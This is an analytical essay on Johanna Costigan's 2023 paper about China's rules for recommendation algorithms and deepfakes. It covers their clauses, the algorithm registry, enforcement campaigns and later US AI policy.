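# Johanna Costigan on China's rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

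## Johanna Costigan and the argument of her 2023 paper

Johanna M. Costigan is a writer and editor who covers China's technology policy and its technology rivalry with the United States. In April 2023 the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank in New York, published her paper *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a close reading of two early Chinese regulations on artificial intelligence. One governs recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, articles or products a person sees next, and the other governs deepfakes and other AI-made media. Costigan argues that both contain protections a democracy could adapt, but that it should reject the framework of censorship and paternal control surrounding them.

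Costigan is Editor-at-Large of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, and was previously its Managing Editor. Before that, she studied Mandarin in Beijing and Qingdao, spent two years in Shanghai, earned a master's degree in contemporary Chinese studies at Oxford, and, according to her ChinaFile biography, was a junior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute. She contributes regularly to Forbes, and since 2024 she has written The Long Game, a newsletter on science, technology and history in China. She introduced it as a home for subjects that editors "aren't particularly interested in publishing". A good part of it has recently been about AI rules. Between December 2025 and March 2026, she wrote about Chinese draft rules for human-like chatbots, the protection of minors online, and Beijing's fight against mass-produced AI content.

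The paper's text dates it to April 2023. Costigan writes that an open letter calling for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4 had come out "late last month", and Akhil (2023) announced that letter in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter of March 31, 2023.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of both regulations. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan (2024) explains that the CAC dates from 2014, that its central mission has always been online content, and that it belongs to both the Communist Party's bureaucracy and the government. Other ministries sign the final texts when a rule affects their areas of responsibility.

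The CAC works mostly through "provisions" and "measures", which are departmental rules. An agency issues such rules under powers it already holds from statutes of the National People's Congress, the legislature, or from regulations of the State Council, the cabinet. The rules rank below those statutes and regulations but still bind companies. Costigan loosely calls the two texts "laws", but no legislature voted on them, so they are closer to US federal agency rules than to acts of Congress.

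Four sets of rules matter for her argument and its aftermath:

- The **Recommendation Provisions** (in full, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services) also created the algorithm registry, a CAC filing system in which certain companies must describe their algorithms.
- The **Deep Synthesis Provisions** take their name from the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Deepfakes are one part of that.
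- The **Interim Measures** cover generative AI services such as chatbots.
- The **Labeling Measures** specify how companies must mark AI-generated content.

All four place most of their duties on the provider, the company that offers the service to users. The dates below for the first two come from Sheehan, and those for the Interim Measures come from Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

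| Rules | Draft | Issued | In force | Signatories besides the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation Provisions | Aug 27, 2021 | Dec 31, 2021 | Mar 1, 2022 | Industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | Jan 28, 2022 | Nov 25, 2022 | Jan 10, 2023 | Industry ministry, police ministry |
| Interim Measures | Apr 11, 2023 | Jul 10, 2023 | Aug 15, 2023 | Six bodies, including the broadcasting regulator |
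| Labeling Measures | Sep 2024 | Mar 2025 | Sep 1, 2025 | Industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |

Costigan writes that the Chinese government, "free from the burden of compromise", can settle its internal differences quickly and in secret. She is right about the speed, but the record on secrecy is mixed. Although most drafting happens behind closed doors, Sheehan describes a process in which a bureau inside the CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, circulate the draft to other ministries, publish it for comment and then bargain over it again. This process involves a good deal of compromise, though outside a parliament.

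### What Costigan argues

Costigan begins by contrasting China, which had written binding rules with specific duties, complaint channels and penalties, with the United States, which in the spring of 2023 was mainly spending money. She cites the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, in which the Biden administration responded to the "revolutionary changes" of AI and quantum computing by promising public investment, and the Congressional AI Caucus, whose vice chairs presented research funding as a route to ethical AI without explaining how one would lead to the other. Representative Ted Lieu of California, one of the few members pressing for regulation, conceded that Congress could hardly pass a law for each use of AI and proposed a dedicated agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Costigan rates the European Union's work above both countries'. She writes that regulating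 the use of AI in 2023 "would not be premature" but late.

She also credits Beijing with being good at "formulating and implementing" such rules. The paper supports the claim about formulating them much better than the claim about implementing them. Costigan says that outsiders cannot know how Chinese authorities will apply the rules, and that this is "by design". Her evidence is therefore the wording of the rules, for which she asks only "limited appreciation".

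Costigan finds that many of the clauses are not inherently authoritarian. Providers of face- and voice-editing tools must prompt users to notify the person whose features they are editing and get that person's consent. Providers must also put conspicuous labels on several kinds of synthetic media and run portals for complaints and appeals. The Recommendation Provisions bar fake accounts and address addiction among minors. Costigan thinks almost anyone would want to be told that someone had captured and manipulated their likeness, and observes that the references to national security would not look strange in an American statute.

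Costigan says bluntly that the same documents also serve Party control. Both require companies to carry forward the core socialist values, the Party's official list of national, social and personal values. Recommendation services must "actively transmit positive energy", a phrase she calls one of Xi Jinping's favorite euphemisms for censorship. Deepfake services must dispel "rumors", and in practice the Party decides what counts as a rumor, including in accounts of its own history. Because many of the duties are vague, officials can choose which companies have broken them, and when. Costigan also sees hypocrisy in the government banning manipulative fake accounts while flooding platforms with its own.

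Her most distinctive claim concerns where this control comes from. She ties it to what she calls Xi's "techno-patriarchy", an effort to be the only father figure in the country. The evidence is a run of events from 2020 to 2022. Regulators stopped the share offering of Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticized them. In September 2021 they banned "sissy men" from television. They restricted online fan groups, private tutoring and the hours minors could spend on video games, and in 2022 a Party congress promoted no woman to the top leadership body. (She also lists the ride-hailing company Didi among the blocked share offerings, but Didi's shares began trading in New York in June 2021, days before the CAC opened its review of the company.)

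For theory, Costigan relies on Wang and Chen's *From ‘motherland’ to ‘daddy state’*, which traces how Chinese nationalist talk moved from the image of a violated mother to a rich and powerful "daddy". In that language, capital stands for masculinity, and the public becomes consumers under patriarchal protection. When Ma posted on the social network Weibo in 2014, on the day he was ranked the richest person in Asia, thousands of the roughly 8,000 replies called him "daddy". Costigan suggests that perhaps this adoration helped provoke Xi to punish him.

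Costigan concludes by telling Washington that it says it wants to outcompete China but leaves the writing of AI rules to China. She argues that American criticism of China's rules is "easy to discount" until the United States has its own versions. She recommends that it borrow selectively from the Chinese rules, and writes that "the race to regulate should catch up with the race to innovate". She does not supply a model bill or a list of clauses to copy.

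Others held similar views. Graham Webster, who runs DigiChina, argued in January 2023 that the world could learn from China's early attempt to deal with deepfakes despite the difference in political systems (Fortune, 2023). A contributor to ChinaFile's June 2026 forum, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, explained that even for governments with other goals, "China may show which levers work and which don't."

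### Does patriarchy explain the clauses?

Costigan uses the word patriarchy to mean both paternalism, the idea that the state knows what is good for its citizens as a parent does for a child, and enforced gender roles. Paternalism is easy to see in the AI rules, as in the clauses on minors' habits and on "positive energy". Enforced gender roles are much harder to find, since none of the clauses she quotes mentions men, women or gender. She connects the rules to gender through the word "mainstream". Regulators accused fan groups of threatening "mainstream values", which she reads as code for "manly", and the Recommendation Provisions also tell companies to be "oriented towards mainstream values".

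Sheehan instead traces that requirement to a dispute over ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, that had nothing to do with masculinity. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and would not push values on its readers. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, replied within weeks that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In April 2018, after a year of criticism, the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for which story led the news, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. A rule telling companies to steer trending lists toward "mainstream" content follows directly from that dispute.

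Other clauses have even less to do with Xi's self-image. The Deep Synthesis Provisions go back to a face-swap video of two actresses that went viral in February 2019. The term "deep synthesis" came from the research arm of Tencent, a technology company that wanted a less alarming word than "deepfake". Advisers who worked on the Recommendation Provisions told Sheehan that the protections for gig workers came from a 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery riders. The market regulator probably asked for the clause on monopolies. Sheehan finds that Xi sets a general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers have shaped the content of the rules.

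Hong Kong Free Press (2021) attributes the "sissy men" ban to the National Radio and Television Administration, which signed neither of the regulations Costigan examines. However, the administration had co-signed a 2019 rule on deepfakes in online video, and it later signed the Interim Measures.

Other sources still support her account of gender politics under Xi. Chen and Lu, in *Discursive state feminism in the Xi era*, studied the *People's Daily* from 2012 to 2024 and found that it treats feminism as a Western and elitist idea. Pan Wang, in *(Wo)men's Voices, Rights, and the Vision of the State*, describes renewed Party efforts in 2021 to promote traditional femininity and a more rugged manhood. The Conversation connects the television ban to the pressure on technology companies, whose platforms host the celebrities concerned. But this evidence is about the campaigns around the AI rules,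 not the rules themselves. Wang and Chen's article is also about nationalist language and does not deal with AI regulation.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the pressure on technology companies has risen and fallen while Xi has led China throughout. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides the period into cycles: a reassertion of control over tech companies that ended in 2022, a looser "Catch-Up Era" meant to revive growth, and a new phase that began with the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025. Angela Zhang likewise attributes the leniency of 2023 to a weak economy and American chip controls, and names fear of losing control over public discourse as the main driver of Chinese AI regulation. Costigan saw that the crackdown was ending but argued that the impulse behind it remained. That may be so, but a constant impulse cannot explain why the rules tightened in one year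 and eased in another.

Costigan's main thesis does not depend on the claim about patriarchy and is probably stronger without it. If the problem with the rules is information control, a reader can identify the clauses that impose it and leave them out. A patriarchal outlook present throughout the text would be much harder to remove.

### Can the protections stand alone?

China has no independent courts and no free press to watch how the CAC uses its discretion. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, wrote about the draft Interim Measures a month after Costigan and found the same mixture she had, with provisions on privacy, transparency and redress next to a duty to reflect socialist values. His conclusion was more guarded than hers. He argued that principles promoted as democratic "can just as easily be used to protect authoritarian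 states", and that the outcome depends on the strength of institutions and oversight. He also noted that the draft covered only private companies and left out the government's own use of AI. Costigan mentions the gravest case of that use, the facial recognition systems that track Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but does not criticize the rules for the omission.

The delivery riders show how much this matters. They gained a clause protecting their pay and rest, but riders who act together to enforce it risk arrest. Police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, and they arrested a prominent labor organizer shortly after a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021. Both large delivery platforms told the algorithm registry that they had loosened their time limits, but Sheehan reports anecdotal evidence that the work remains grueling.

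This objection only partly answers Costigan. It casts doubt on whether the protections work in China, but she proposes adopting them in a country with independent courts and newspapers. Some of the ideas had already come to China from the United States. Chinese regulators and scholars studied New York City's debates on algorithmic transparency, and early Chinese press coverage of deepfakes drew heavily on American research. A consent rule for face-swapping does not depend on one-party government. However, American lawmakers lack proof that it works, because that proof would have to come from Chinese enforcement, which outsiders see only in part.

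A second objection concerns speech. In *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) ranked six jurisdictions on how well their policies protect expression in AI and placed China last, behind the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea and India. They call the Chinese system "censorship by design" because vague terms such as "social order" let officials suppress almost anything, and companies censor in advance to be safe. They want democracies to answer Beijing's proposals for global AI rules with their own model, built on free expression, and warn that democracies are already drifting toward vague duties to prevent harm.

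Costigan anticipates the first half of this in her paper. She calls the rumor clause a tool of speech control and rejects it. But she argues against dismissing the rules as a whole because of it, since harmful uses of AI exist in democracies too, and refusing to regulate them leaves their regulation to Beijing. She offers less on the second half. Her own leading example of a provision that is "not inherently authoritarian" is preventing the circulation of deepfakes, but when California restricted political deepfakes, a federal judge struck the law down, holding that the state "cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content". A clause can have no authoritarian purpose and still violate the First Amendment. Consent rules and off switches look safer, since no official has to decide what is true. Mandatory labels are somewhere in between, because they compel companies to speak.

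### The United States since 2023

Costigan's account of American inaction is now out of date in several places. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It is the closest federal counterpart to the deepfake protections she admired, but it is far narrower, with no general labeling requirement and no coverage of cloned voices or political fakes.

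The states have done more than Washington. Minnesota and Texas, like California, have restricted political deepfakes, and Colorado has passed a broad AI act, which had not taken effect when Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama wrote in December 2025. A California law of September 2025, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Costigan looked almost entirely at Washington and so gave little thought to state laws. Angela Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, considers them an American advantage because states can experiment and courts can review the results, while China's centralized system is more volatile.

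By contrast, a White House executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules the administration considers too onerous. The argument from competition that Costigan criticized in 2023 remains influential, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents its use in both parties. In her newsletter in December 2025, Costigan called "China" the AI firms' "preferred excuse" for playing down safety.

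Six months later, President Trump used the argument himself when he canceled the signing of an order on government testing of powerful AI models hours before the ceremony. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The version he signed in June 2026 cut the testing period before a model's release from ninety days to thirty and left participation voluntary, which fell far short of the written, enforceable duties Costigan had asked for.

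## The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the algorithm registry

Costigan wanted Washington to study the duties written into China's rules. The first of these rules, the Recommendation Provisions, has 35 articles and covers much more than news feeds. Article 2 includes algorithms that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The same rules can therefore apply to a video app, a search engine, an online shop and a food-delivery service. The text never uses the term "artificial intelligence", as Sheehan points out, although most of the systems it covers rely on machine learning.

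Costigan quotes China Law Translate's translation. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), by Rogier Creemers, differs slightly in wording. For example, it has "vigorously disseminate positive energy" where Costigan quotes "actively transmit positive energy." It also lists the changes between the draft and the final text.

### What providers must do

| Articles | Duty | Fine set in the Provisions? |
|---|---|---|
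| 6, 11 | Spread "positive energy" and favor "mainstream" content on home screens, trending lists and pop-ups | No |
| 8 | Build no models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Yes |
| 10 | Keep unlawful or harmful keywords out of user profiles | Yes |
| 14 | Create no fake accounts or fake likes, and do not manipulate trending lists | Yes |
| 15 | Do not use algorithms to restrict competitors unreasonably | No |
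| 16, 17 | Explain the algorithm, and let users refuse personalization and delete their tags | Yes |
| 18, 19 | Protect minors and the elderly | No |
| 20 | Protect the pay and rest of workers whom an algorithm dispatches | No |
| 21 | Do not set unreasonably different prices based on consumers' habits | No |
| 22 | Run a channel for complaints | Yes |
| 24, 26 | File with the algorithm registry and display the filing number | Yes |

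A provider that breaks one of the duties marked "yes" first gets a warning or a formal criticism, with a deadline for fixing the problem. If it refuses to comply, or if the violation is serious, officials suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Under Article 32, officials handle breaches of the duties marked "no" according to whatever other laws and rules apply.

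The maximum fine is roughly $15,000, which is trivial for a large platform. Chinese regulators can penalize such companies far more heavily under other laws. Meituan, one of the two big delivery platforms, paid an antitrust fine of $530 million, according to Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. Under the Provisions, the suspension of updates is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

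### One app's obligations

A company that launches a short-video app with a personalized feed must file its algorithm within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment, because such a feed can influence public opinion. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number. The app must then display that number with a link to the public part of the filing.

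Article 18 forbids companies from pushing anything to minors that may lead them to "imitate unsafe conduct", so a company may not recommend clips of people climbing construction cranes to a fifteen-year-old, even one who keeps watching them. It may note the same interest in an adult and recommend more such clips, provided it has not designed the model to foster addiction. The company must also offer a version of the service suited to minors. When it finds an unlawful clip, it must stop the clip from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the CAC. When it finds an unlabeled AI-generated clip, it must label the clip before letting it circulate further.

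Article 17 entitles users to delete the tags that an app has attached to them. It also requires the company behind the app to offer either a feed that ignores their personal characteristics or a "convenient option" for switching recommendations off, and the company may choose which. Article 11 still applies when a user switches recommendations off. The company must fill its home page and trending lists with "mainstream" information and keep a mechanism for staff to intervene by hand, so the user sees something closer to an edited selection.

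### Origins of the rules

Since its dispute with Toutiao, the Party had wanted an editor for algorithmic recommendations. In September 2017, the website of the *People's Daily* ran articles against recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. They complained of vulgar content, copyright problems and readers trapped in an "information cocoon", a term the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced in 2006 for people seeing only what already pleases them. Sheehan traces the complaint through to CAC rules of December 2019, which sorted online content into positive, negative and illegal and required platforms to intervene manually in their trending lists. A year later, the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of subjects that needed legislation.

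In July 2021, a month before the CAC published its draft rules, seven government bodies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to use a "moderate algorithm" instead. Article 20, the clause on workers, is vaguer. It tells companies to protect workers' rights to pay, rest and vacation and to improve the algorithms that set them.

The final text also added protections for the elderly and a ban on algorithmically generated fake news. But DigiChina notes that Article 10 no longer included the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", a protection that a democratic reader might have wanted.

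### Minors, addiction and "positive energy"

In her Asia Society paper, Costigan calls the opening of Article 18, which forbids pushing harmful information to minors, a "promising start". She also accepts the effort to prevent addiction, since apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, depend on their algorithms to attract users and, "more dangerously", to addict them. But she objects to the article's examples of harm, which include conduct "contrary to social mores" and "negative habits". She thinks these reveal the Party's claim to a monopoly on morality.

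Costigan is right about the two phrases. Officials who banned "sissy men" from television could easily find that a boy band violates social mores. But she quotes the whole list as evidence, and it begins with unsafe behavior, which any parent would recognize as a harm. Article 8, which she does not discuss, would have suited her argument better. It applies to adults as well as minors, it covers the design of a model instead of the morality of a video, and violating it carries a fine under the Provisions.

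Besides "positive energy", Costigan objects to the ban on disrupting "economic and social order", which she thinks gives officials close to carte blanche. The Diplomat (2021) had made a similar distinction about the draft a year and a half earlier, welcoming the articles on specific harms but calling the language about values "paternalistic and authoritarian".

Costigan's charge of hypocrisy over fake accounts concerns Article 14, which she says bars companies from manipulating other users, though the Chinese text refers to manipulating user accounts. She could also have pointed to a contradiction between Articles 14 and 11. Article 14 forbids providers from suppressing information or controlling trending searches to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to favor mainstream content in those searches, so companies may shape opinion only in the approved direction.

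Costigan returned to the subject of children in February 2026 with *Which Internet Keeps Kids Safer?*, an issue of her newsletter. She introduces it by saying that the spotlight is "finally" on social media companies' responsibility to protect minors.

### The clauses she leaves out

The 2023 paper does not mention the right to switch off personalization, the protections for gig workers, the limits on price discrimination or the registry. The omission is odd in a paper meant to identify rules worth borrowing, because the off switch and the pricing limits are easier to separate from Party control than Article 18 is. A regulator can check whether a switch works, or whether two customers see different prices for the same hotel room, without deciding which ideas are healthy.

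That distinction is also the best answer to the harshest reading of the rules. Bundtzen (2022), in *What China’s Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism, accuses China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance". She grants that the stated concerns, such as user control, transparency and safe design, are the same ones behind the European Union's Digital Services Act. But she argues that officials can use the tags and logs that companies keep to monitor the public mood, and that any choice a user makes stays within the limits of the Party's position. (She also lists the ban on biased tags among the protections, although it had been cut from the final text.)

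Bundtzen sees the Provisions as a warning to democracies. Once a law requires platforms to promote certain content, someone has to decide what deserves promotion, and a measure that looks like a change to the system becomes a rule about speech. She prefers measures that ignore content, such as removing the share button after a post has been shared twice in succession, or letting users choose an outside company to curate their feed. By that standard, the "positive energy" requirement fails completely, much of Article 18 is doubtful, and the off switch is acceptable. In China, users who turn recommendations off still see a feed full of mainstream values, but that is because of Article 11, which another country need not copy.

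It is less clear whether the switch helps users. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, tested it on Taobao, a shopping app, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Xiong's article, *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, appeared in Chinese the day after the rules took effect and was published in English by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Xiong took some time to find the settings, even while looking for them. With personalization off, Zhihu's "Select" page showed at most three new items a day, along with old answers and duplicates, and never drew on the site's own list of popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was thinning the feed to push users back. This is one person's rough count from the first days of the rules, but it points to a weakness in Article 17, which requires a switch but sets no standard for the service that remains. Xiong proposed requiring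 express permission before any personalization, as European privacy law does for cookies.

The worker clause is weaker evidence for Costigan's argument. Meituan's public filing describes an algorithm that calculates four possible delivery times and shows the customer the longest. Its rival Ele.me wrote that it does not use the minimum time and lets riders ask for more time in difficult conditions. An employee at one of the companies told Sheehan and Du that adjusting the algorithm had become a top engineering priority. It is hard to tell how much of the pressure to do so came from Article 20, given the public outrage and the more specific instruction of July 2021.

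Adding these clauses would strengthen Costigan's claim that the rules contain usable ideas, but would do little to support her claim that America must learn them from China, because Europe was already working on several of them. In November 2026 it also acted directly against addictive design. The EU found that TikTok's recommendation system has a "rabbit-hole effect", drawing users deeper by showing them more of the same, and the company faces a fine if it does not fix the problem, according to Caixin's *欧盟认定TikTok推荐机制有危害 若不解决将被罚款* (2026).

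### The algorithm registry

Providers have to file only if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Provisions define neither phrase, and companies were at first unsure whom the requirement covered. The first filings ranged from search filters to apps that recommend parenting tips. The registry also includes algorithms that dispatch delivery riders.

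The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Each was usually a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, which amounts to this formula:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

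The entry does not explain how Weibo measures any of these quantities or sets the coefficient. They observe that an outsider could have guessed as much.

Companies tell the government considerably more, as Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the user manual on the registry's website. Companies must give the name and source of every dataset used in training, both open-source and self-built, and say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must also upload a security self-assessment and fill in sections on the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks. The manual does not define security, so the assessment could cover censorship, technical attacks, or both. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies hand over their code, as some foreign observers had assumed they did.

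The CAC may also not have been able to do much with this information in the early days. At one meeting, ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to its officials. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was worthwhile for the regulator, because it shows officials the gaps in their knowledge and gives them a framework for demanding more information. That prediction held up when the CAC began to make filing a condition for releasing chatbots.

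Sheehan found two possible sources for the idea of a registry. In 2016, a student died after undergoing a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry so that the public and regulators could learn whether Baidu had tampered with its results. Later, during the drafting of the Provisions, an expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of algorithms that city agencies use, which helps citizens watch their government. China's registry instead covers companies' algorithms, and the state sees far more of it than citizens do.

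For Costigan's purposes, the registry is worth borrowing only after some redesign. An American version would need informative public entries and would have to include the government's own systems. Sheehan and Du compare the Chinese registry with model cards, the short documents in which AI developers describe a model's data, uses and performance. Model cards often report whether a system works equally well for different groups, but the Chinese registry is not set up for the public to judge bias.

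### Enforcement

Costigan distinguishes standing rules from campaigns. She cites the economist Huang Yiping, who urged the leadership to give up "campaign-style rectification". She suggests that AI regulations that outlast the crackdowns are partly a sign of effective governance. In practice, the CAC has relied heavily on campaigns to enforce the Recommendation Provisions. The first ran from April to December 2022. Companies evaluated and corrected their own algorithms, while officials inspected some companies on site and oversaw the filings.

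A second campaign began on November 24, 2024. The CAC and the three ministries that had co-signed the Provisions gave companies until the end of the year to inspect themselves, planned to verify the results in January, and set February 14, 2025 as the final date. *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (Lim, 2024) lists information cocoons, addictive techniques, discriminatory pricing and unrealistic delivery times among the targets. The campaign notice barred platforms from using a customer's age, occupation or spending level to vary the price of the same product, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. This rule is much more precise than the word "unreasonably" in Article 21. Delivery platforms also had to disclose how they estimate times and plan routes, and to hear riders' appeals over delays from accidents or bad weather,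 China Daily reported.

The Provisions already required almost everything on this list. The campaign came nearly three years after the rules took effect, and there would have been little reason for it if companies had been complying.

It produced visible changes. Douyin added a page where users can review what they have watched and adjust their preferences, and the social platform Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*. TechNode (2025) reported that Douyin's vice president, Li Liang, denied that its algorithm creates filter bubbles. The CAC conceded in May 2025 that the new functions were not good enough and the quality of recommended content was still poor, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025).

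In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to publish the principles, aims and workings of their algorithms, and Douyin, Baidu, Weibo and Meituan were in the first batch, MLex (2025) reported. Article 16 of the 2022 rules already required this.

In May 2026, the CAC announced that 14 shopping, travel and delivery platforms had made 63 improvements and 139 commitments under a trial "negative list" for algorithms, according to TechNode (2026). The travel site Qunar promised to curb price discrimination against repeat customers, which Article 21 had forbidden four years earlier. The counts come from the regulator and the companies, and they do not show whether prices became fairer or riders safer.

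The CAC was quicker to name and punish companies over their trending lists. In September 2025 it disciplined Xiaohongshu, Weibo, the video app Kuaishou, Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser within two weeks, according to Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025). Kuaishou's offense was a list full of celebrity gossip and minor topics. Weibo received a warning and a deadline for corrections. China Daily reported that in the Weibo and Kuaishou cases the CAC relied on its older content rules, in force since March 2020, rather than the Recommendation Provisions.

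Zhuang Rongwen, who signed the Provisions as head of the CAC, counts more than 60 special operations across content control as a whole between 2021 and 2025. They removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts, according to his article, translated in Cowhig's *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026). In July 2026, more than four years after Article 18 took effect, the regulator also opened a four-month nationwide campaign to protect minors online, according to China Daily's *Nationwide campaign launched to bolster online protection of minors* (2026).

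## The 2023 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media

The Deep Synthesis Provisions regulate the companies whose tools make AI-generated clips, while the Recommendation Provisions cover the platforms that spread them. Costigan drew most of her examples of sensible Chinese regulation from the deepfake rules.

### What counts as deep synthesis

Article 23 breaks deep synthesis down into six groups of technology. In one English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), they are:

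- text, including changes of style and question-and-answer dialogue
- speech, including text-to-speech and voice conversion
- music and other sounds
- faces, gestures and other bodily features in images and video
- all other images, including the enhancement and restoration of pictures
- digital characters and virtual scenes

The rules sort the technologies they cover into groups, with chatbots in the first and face swapping in another. The heads of the CAC and two ministries signed the rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules took effect within six weeks of ChatGPT's release, although the regulators had mainly been worried about faked video.

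In addition to the provider's duties, the rules place some on the "technical supporter", a company that supplies the model or tool behind someone else's service, and a few on users.

### Origins and the claim of a world first

The face-swap video went viral in February 2019, and at the end of August a company released Zao, an app that let people put their own faces on actors in film clips. Zao topped China's download charts within days. Users then noticed that its terms gave the company free and permanent rights to their images, and the industry ministry summoned the company over its handling of personal data.

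In November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video that required prominent labels on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning or virtual reality, and banned the use of such technology for fake news. Officials said at the time that deepfakes could spread "illegal and harmful information" and endanger national security, according to *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* (Lee, 2024), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. A Chinese security journal later warned more specifically that criminals could use deepfakes to impersonate officials, manipulate the stock market or fake emergencies.

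In her Asia Society paper, Costigan calls the Deep Synthesis Provisions "the world's first effort by a major regulatory agency" to restrain deep synthesis. But the same agency had helped to issue the 2019 rules three years earlier, which contradicts her claim. Texas and California also passed deepfake laws in 2019, though these came from legislatures and covered only elections and pornography. Lee's claim that China was "one of the first countries" with thorough rules is safer. The Provisions were probably the first binding rules to cover synthetic text, sound, images and virtual scenes together.

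### The duties, and Costigan's view of each

| Articles | Duty | Costigan in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | Promote core socialist values and keep to the correct political direction | Objects |
| 6 | Do not harm national security or the nation's image, and make no fake news | Objects to the "image" clause |
| 9 | Check users' identities before letting them publish | Does not discuss |
| 10 | Review what users enter and what the tool produces | Objects to the category of "negative" content |
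| 11 | Refute false information made with the service | Objects |
| 12 | Run a channel for complaints and appeals, with published time limits | Welcomes |
| 14 | Prompt users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit | Welcomes |
| 15, 19, 20 | Assess security and file with the algorithm registry | Does not discuss |
| 16 | Put an unobtrusive mark in all output | Does not discuss |
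| 17 | Put a visible label on output that could mislead the public | Welcomes |
| 18 | Do not remove or hide marks and labels | Does not discuss |

Unlike the Recommendation Provisions, the 2023 rules set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers officials to the penalties in other laws. Article 21 also lets officials order a company to stop registering new users or suspend part of its service if they find a significant security risk.

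### A face-swap app, its user and the person depicted

A company that wants to launch an app that puts any face into a film clip, for example, must assess the app's security or hire a specialist to do so, because the app edits faces. If the app could influence public opinion, the company must also file its algorithm with the registry. App stores must verify the assessment and the filing.

A user then signs up with a phone number or an identity document and uploads a photograph of a colleague. The app must prompt the user to notify the colleague and obtain the colleague's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. The company checks both the photograph and the finished clip for forbidden material. It adds a hidden mark to the clip, and also a visible label because viewers might mistake the clip for real footage. The user may not crop out the label.

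The colleague has the weakest position of the three. Costigan describes Article 14 as "mandating individual notification", but the company only has to display a reminder. It doesn't have to contact the colleague or check that the user has asked anyone. A colleague who comes across the clip can complain to the company or go to court.

Courts now provide the more important protection. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that bar people from creating or distributing recognizable digital replicas of others without their consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). These consent requirements are much closer to the protection Costigan had in mind than an on-screen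 reminder is.

The rules still leave victims to act after the damage is done. When the billiards player Wang Sinuo discovered pornographic videos that appeared to show her, she had to denounce them as AI-generated and announce legal action herself, Zhang reported for Jiemian News in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*.

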